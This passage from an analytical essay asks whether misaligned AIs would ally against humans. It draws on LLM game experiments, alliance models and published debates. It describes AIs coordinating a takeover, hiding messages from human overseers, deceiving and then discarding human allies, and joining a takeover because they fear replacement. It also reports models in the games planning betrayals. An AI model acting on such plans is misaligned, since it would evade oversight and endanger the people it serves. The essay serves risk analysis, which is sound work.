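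|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | F | W |
| 2 | Q | Q | H |
| 3 | Q | Q | Q |
| 4 | F | F | F |
| 5 | Z | Z | Z |

In round 1, Z proposed an alliance to X, and they agreed not to vote against each other that round. By round 3, X had renewed this agreement and made a similar one with P. Their main rivals were Q and F, who had a pact of their own. Q noticed that X and P were using almost the same phrases and accused them of secretly coordinating. X, P and Z then voted against Q, and F left in the next round.

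Only the three partners remained. X could not vote against itself, so it had to vote against one of the two players it had made agreements with. X and P both voted against Z. X told the jury that it had strong ties with Z but had found Z's last speech slightly less practical than P's, and described its choice as "rule-first, not loyalty-first".

The agreements X renewed in round 3 had an exception for evasive, contradictory or chaotic behaviour. This vague wording made it easy to present a betrayal as principled, much as the Yalta terms left Stalin room to do what he wanted in Poland. X gained little from it, because the jury chose P.

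Murphy also found that models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, while Anthropic's models showed no clear sign of it. The players' names did not reveal who had made them, so the models may have preferred a familiar style of argument. This result and the games between copies of Gemini together suggest that similar AIs might stay allies more easily, though neither tests that directly.

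### How much the rules and instructions matter

These games make betrayal look more likely than it would be among real victors. X, P and Z could not share first place, but real victors can usually divide land or factories. The games therefore show that models can plan a betrayal when they need one to win. They don't show that models would betray an ally when they could have a good share of the spoils instead.

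Instructions can also change how a model plays. Duffy and colleagues found that a small model, Devstral-Small, won three games out of ten with their basic prompt and nine out of ten when they demanded that it attack and told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". A misaligned AI's own goals might make it more or less aggressive than either prompt did.

Models may also be imitating their training data, which probably includes many accounts of Diplomacy, *Survivor* and the prisoner's dilemma, in which players are expected to scheme. The stakes were even lower than in the Munich experiments because, as Murphy acknowledges, the models received no reward for winning.

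Newer models have replaced all the ones used in these games. The Diplomacy results are the most out of date. Murphy's are the most recent for a game with one winner, but they don't include a rate of broken promises to compare with the earlier one.

### Programs and strategies that players can read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, play each other by writing programs that could read the opponent's code. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten rounds, and each copy rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous one.

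The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the models relied more on earlier rounds. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the higher-scoring types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a less familiar game about collecting coins, the type that simply maximised its score always took over. The experiment did not include a comparison in which the programs could not read each other's code, so it cannot show whether reading code increased cooperation.

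*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player sees the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decided whether the first strategy required splitting the sum or keeping it. The strategy that shared only with strategies that would share with it came first, and the one that always kept everything came last.

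Even strategies designed to support cooperation could clash. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, because that helps exploiters survive. Another protected generous players by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. When the two met, each kept everything. AIs that could read each other perfectly might disagree in the same way about how to treat a third party. But a person wrote these strategies in advance, so the tournament does not show which ones an AI would choose for itself.

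### Promises that the models cannot break

The best evidence that commitments help comes from experiments with a proper baseline. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model tried to cross a board of coloured squares. Each copy needed chips of the right colour to move, and earned points for reaching the goal and for the chips it had left.

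The players could promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Without a contract, the six models on average failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises when they came due. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, though some players may have run out of chips.

In other versions, the players could first negotiate a contract. One kind listed the payments in a form that a program could carry out automatically, and a player without the chips to pay scored zero. For the other kind, a separate model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. On boards where each player needed the other's help, the results were:

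| Type of agreement | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract carried out by a program | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. They covered about as many squares as the other contracts, but players who had one made fewer other deals, often because they wrongly thought the contract already gave them enough.

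When only one player could reach the goal alone, the automatic contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A dominant victor might therefore see little reason to sign such a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-4.1, and paired each model only with itself.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and paired different models with each other. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any help, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always refused to cooperate.

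The researchers then let the models propose contracts and vote on which to use. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A contract could make a lone defector give the cooperator 1.5 points, which would leave each with 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn less than the 2 points from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector would earn more than the 1 point from defecting too. Each player would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

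In another version, the models could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they all knew. It might cooperate if both players had used it and defect if only one had. This is close to the programs Tennenholtz described. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first with equal numbers of each model and then after the same kind of population simulation that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran:

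| What was available | Equal numbers | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

Giving models a record of a new partner's past behaviour helped much less, with results between 23 and 32 per cent. The large gains from contracts and mediators suggest that even models that pursue only their own score will use binding agreements when they can. The simulation also shows that cooperation can survive competition, though competition reduced cooperation when no such help was available.

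Repeated play worked well without any binding promise, but it would not protect Fearon's gunslingers from a first shot. Contracts and mediators would protect them only if nobody could disable the contracts or mediators. In both experiments, the researchers' software enforced the agreements, and no player could gain the power to switch it off.

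## Whether fear of a later betrayal would keep AIs from joining forces

AIs that could make binding commitments, as the language models did with contracts and mediators, would have less reason to fight each other after defeating humans. They would also have less to fear from joining forces. Reliable commitments could remove the distrust that some people hope would keep misaligned AIs from attacking humans together.

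### How a binding division changes the decision

The three rivals in the earlier example, which is based on the model by Polborn and Polborn with α = 2, could be two AIs, with powers of 0.25 and 0.35, and humanity, with 0.40. Together the AIs would beat humanity with probability 0.69. But without binding promises the weaker AI stays out, because it expects only about 0.23 from the alliance, compared with 0.25 from peace.

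If the AIs can bind themselves to divide the spoils in proportion to their power, the weaker AI will keep 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42 per cent, of everything they win. Its expected payoff is then 0.69 × 0.42, or about 0.29, which is enough for it to join. The stronger AI expects 0.40, compared with 0.35 from peace. It would expect more if it could betray its partner after they won, but the weaker AI, foreseeing that, would not join.

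These numbers are only an illustration, not estimates for real AIs. Nobody can measure power on such a scale, and humanity would not act as a single player. The example shows that a commitment that prevents an alliance from collapsing after victory can also make the alliance more likely to form.

Humans could use binding agreements as well, if AIs believed them. With the same powers, each side can expect the following:

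| What happens | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| The AIs attack the humans, with no binding division | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| The AIs attack the humans, with a binding division | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| The weaker AI and the humans attack the stronger AI, with a binding division | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| The stronger AI and the humans attack the weaker AI, with a binding division | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

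Each AI would do slightly better in a binding alliance with the humans than in one with the other AI. Which alliance forms therefore depends largely on who can make believable agreements with whom.

Staying out may also be dangerous for the weaker AI, because the stronger AI and the humans could attack it together. Polborn and Polborn point out that a rival who fears this may accept an alliance that is worth less to it than peace. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model is in a similar position. If it thought its chance of losing everything in peacetime was above about 6 per cent, it would prefer to join the stronger AI even without a binding division.

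### Why AIs might side with each other

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs with different goals would still ally, because humans could not take part in their negotiations on equal terms. AIs might hide messages in ordinary text without people being able to detect them. They might even cooperate without communicating, if each knew that the others reasoned the same way and would reach the same decision.

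Ruthenis thinks a simpler argument is enough. Suppose two rival industrial nations want a tribe's land, and a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. The two nations understand each other far better than the tribe understands either of them, and meet far more often. They soon work out what the tribe is planning. The nation that was going to be trapped makes its rival a better offer, and they exploit the tribe together.

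A reader of the essay objected that real colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, with local peoples on both sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the reader thought their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis replied by asking how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides.

Kokotajlo drew a similar lesson from colonial history in an online discussion of Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). European powers fought each other constantly, yet still divided up much of the world. He expected rival AI factions to recruit human supporters at first, mostly by lying to them, and to discard them once the factions had settled their own conflict. As AIs grew stronger, humans would also become less useful as allies. This is a commitment problem for humans, since an AI that needs their help now may not need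 it later.

He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who predicted that twenty superintelligent AIs would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans could not reason reliably about the AIs' code and so could not join their agreements.

Another participant doubted that AIs would naturally unite against humans, because people build them and each AI starts out serving particular people. Kokotajlo answered by imagining an island, Atlantis, that starts hiring European workers in 1500 but forbids its own people to learn European ideas. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge. The story gives good reason to doubt that starting out as servants would keep AIs obedient, but weaker reason to expect them to act together, because the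 islanders could lose control to newcomers who were still competing with each other.

### Why humans might have AI allies

The reader who disputed the colonial history expected AIs to form two coalitions. AIs that partly shared human goals would side with humans, and the others would unite in response, much as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. Whether this would happen depends on how many AIs shared human goals. If every AI were misaligned, humans would have to offer some of them something to win them as allies.

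In the numerical example, the humans could keep the weaker AI out of the alliance by raising its share in peacetime from 0.25 to just over 0.29. They would keep about 0.36, more than the 0.31 they expect if the AIs attack. But the stronger AI could respond by offering its partner more. It could offer up to 0.34 before it would prefer peace, and if the humans matched that offer, they would be no better off than if the AIs attacked.

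But war is usually destructive, which helps the humans. If it destroyed a tenth of everything, the stronger AI could offer only about 0.27, which the humans could match by giving up 0.02. They might need to give up even less to satisfy an AI that valued each further gain less than the last.

Humans have some advantages in making offers to AIs that might otherwise join a takeover. They can use courts and property laws that they already have reasons to uphold, whereas the AIs planning the takeover would be making promises to each other while deceiving everyone else. An AI that accepted a human offer could also expose the others' plot. But humans might not make an offer in time, or might be unable to tell an honest informer from an AI falsely accusing a rival.

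There may also be no rival AIs to recruit. Kokotajlo noted that the AIs might all have similar goals because they were copies of one model or had similar training. In *Agent Island*, models preferred finalists from their own company, which is weak evidence that similar models may favour each other.

People could also make it harder for AIs to plan together. Another reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that software services often handle each request separately and then erase their memory of it. An AI that worked this way would have little chance to negotiate, though companies would lose this protection if they gave AIs long tasks and lasting memories. Kokotajlo thought people might be able to train AIs to be bad at coordinating, but he did not expect this by default.

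### Keeping bargaining power after a takeover

AIs that distrusted each other's promises might try to arrange a takeover that left each able to defend its share. In the example, the stronger AI would receive 58 per cent of the spoils and would have a 66 per cent chance of taking everything if it attacked its partner. If that fight destroyed at least 12 per cent of the spoils, an attack would be worth no more than the agreed share, so the division would be self-enforcing. The weaker AI might ensure losses that large by keeping weapons that could destroy shared factories, or by controlling equipment that both needed.

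A balance of power would let AIs ally without reading each other's code, but it would be hard to arrange. They would have to prepare it while hiding from humans, and it would have to last through the takeover. In several historical cases, the spoils made one victor much stronger than the other. Something similar could happen if one AI captured most of the world's chip factories.

Humans could also try to give an AI lasting bargaining power in return for its help. Property might be enough for an AI with modest goals. Legal rights would be harder to guarantee, because a later government could take them away.

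### The precedent argument

Some writers think AIs would have a selfish reason to leave humans and their property alone. Robin Hanson, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), asked why most people do not band together to kill or rob a small group, such as the retired. He answered that the first such attack is hard to organise and makes later ones easier, so everyone has more reason to fear becoming a victim. A group with many ties to the rest of society can also learn of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other victims.

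Hanson thought this would protect humans if AIs gained power gradually, stayed integrated into human society and obeyed the law throughout. The day before, in *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson had compared life among vastly more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country, where it matters more to a pensioner that the neighbours respect property than that they share the pensioner's values.

Others have built on this to propose giving AIs rights. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, suggests that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly, would have less reason to deceive people, and would have a stake in the legal order they shared with humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. To avoid this, they propose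 letting AIs make contracts and hold property.

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that concern about precedent would protect human property even if AIs no longer wanted to hire humans for anything. He asks why the other forty-nine American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. His main answer is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, so people would work and invest less.

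He cites Soviet Russia, where the economy collapsed after the government confiscated factories and requisitioned crops. That example probably overstates the effect, since the country was also recovering from one war and fighting another.

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI became strong enough to ignore everyone else. It would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property rights, or if they could easily agree to protect only each other's property. He thinks AIs would still have trouble trusting one another, partly because one of them could sabotage an enforcer they built together.

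### Would other AIs expect to be next?

The precedent argument depends on whether an AI that watched others rob humans would feel threatened. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs might rob only those who no longer did useful work, so an AI that was still productive would feel safe. Assadi replied that newer AIs would eventually make it obsolete too, and that it would want to keep its savings when that happened. His reply holds only if AIs expect progress to continue and cannot easily upgrade themselves to keep up.

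Filan also observed that humans kill pigs without worrying that this will encourage AIs to kill humans. Assadi answered that most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He also argued that pigs do not follow a rule against killing that humans could join them in following.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the precedent argument. It argues that AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can collect a hen's eggs without making his neighbours fear for their belongings. AIs might also inspect each other's minds, and so would not have to judge a partner by how it treated humans.

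In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith objects that Hanson too readily assumes that laws protecting humans would still work once AIs held most of the hard power. Katja Grace similarly argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* that the law can protect the weak only while those who hold most of the power remain committed to it.

A recent economic model helps to weigh these arguments, although it is not about AI. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, consider an aggressor with two possible victims. When it attacks one of them, the other has to judge whether it will be next. Let *L* be what a victim loses if the aggressor conquers it, *d* what it costs to fight, and *p* the chance that both victims lose when they fight together. The bystander should help only if its chance of being next is at least

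(*pL* + *d*) / *L*.

If *L* is 1, *d* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, this threshold is 50 per cent.

The bystander also has to consider how much the attack costs the aggressor. In a simple version of the model, the two targets are each worth between 0 and 1 to the aggressor, the first at least as much as the second, and all such combinations are equally likely. If the aggressor expects no resistance, it attacks any target worth more than the cost of attacking, *c*. The bystander's chance of being next is then (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*). This is 67 per cent when the cost is 0.2, so the bystander should help, but only 25 per cent when the cost is 0.6, so the bystander can stay out.

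An aggressor that loses a lot by attacking therefore seems to have had a special reason for choosing its victim. These losses can include damage to its reputation, so a strong taboo against theft may deter attacks but also make any that do happen look exceptional.

An attack on humans would probably look like a special case to other AIs. Humans are biological, might no longer do useful work, and were once able to shut AIs down. A weaker AI could reasonably conclude that none of this applies to it, which is a serious problem for the argument that fear of setting a precedent would keep it from joining the attack. The argument is stronger if there are many kinds of AI, some of them nearly obsolete, and if they own property under the same laws as humans.

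Verifiable commitments could further weaken the fear of a later betrayal. AIs attacking humans could bind themselves to leave a weaker AI alone, and that AI would then have no selfish reason to defend humans. Humans might respond with commitments of their own. Che and colleagues find that collective-defence treaties can help the first victim because they make a bystander worse off if it does nothing.

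### Partners who expected a betrayal

People have often joined forces despite fearing a later fight with their partners. Appian reports that Antony and Octavian had long suspected they would end up fighting each other. Octavian still used Antony's ships to defeat Sextus Pompey. Serbia and Bulgaria allied despite their deep distrust of each other and defeated the Ottomans. In the *Agent Island* game, three allied language models eliminated all their rivals, although the rules allowed only one winner.

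A party might join a coalition despite the risk of a later betrayal because the gamble is worth taking, as it is for the weakest of three nearly equal rivals in Polborn and Polborn's model. The common enemy may also be too dangerous to face alone.

Fear of betrayal had some effect in the experiments, where weak players tended to avoid overly strong partners and the allies in Munich put less into the joint fight when a quarrel was likely. It may also have prevented many alliances in history, since alliances that never formed would leave little trace in the records. Fear might therefore delay or weaken an alliance of AIs, but humans could not safely rely on it.

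### What a falling-out would mean for humans

If the AIs defeated humans and then fell out, humans would probably not benefit. A war between AIs could destroy the farms, power stations and water supplies that people need to survive. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might gain a military advantage by ignoring harm to humans.

Some defeated parties have profited when the victors quarreled. Austria and Britain allied with France within nine months of defeating it, and the Ottomans retook Adrianople when the Balkan allies fought each other. But France and the Ottoman Empire still had governments and armies. Even an army may not be enough, since the Incas never retook Cuzco despite years of Spanish infighting.

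Humans could benefit from a quarrel between AIs only if they survived it and had something the AIs could not easily seize or replace, such as weapons or control of a power supply. Suppose that two AIs have powers of 0.57 and 0.41 and humans have kept 0.02. With α = 2, human help would raise the weaker AI's chance of winning from 34 to 36 per cent. It would then be worth the weaker AI's while to offer humans up to 6 per cent of everything, three times their share of power. But once it had won, it would no longer need them, so humans would need a way to make it keep its promise. Otherwise, they would have to hope that the winner cared about them or that the war left both AIs too weak to stop them. If humans could use any of these opportunities to regain power, their defeat would not have been permanent.

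A falling-out before a takeover would be much more useful to humans than one afterwards. Humans would still control the courts, the police and most data centres, and an AI that feared its partners could warn humans about them. To do so, the weaker AI in the numerical example would need to believe that humans would protect it from the stronger one and would still keep their promise once the stronger one was gone.
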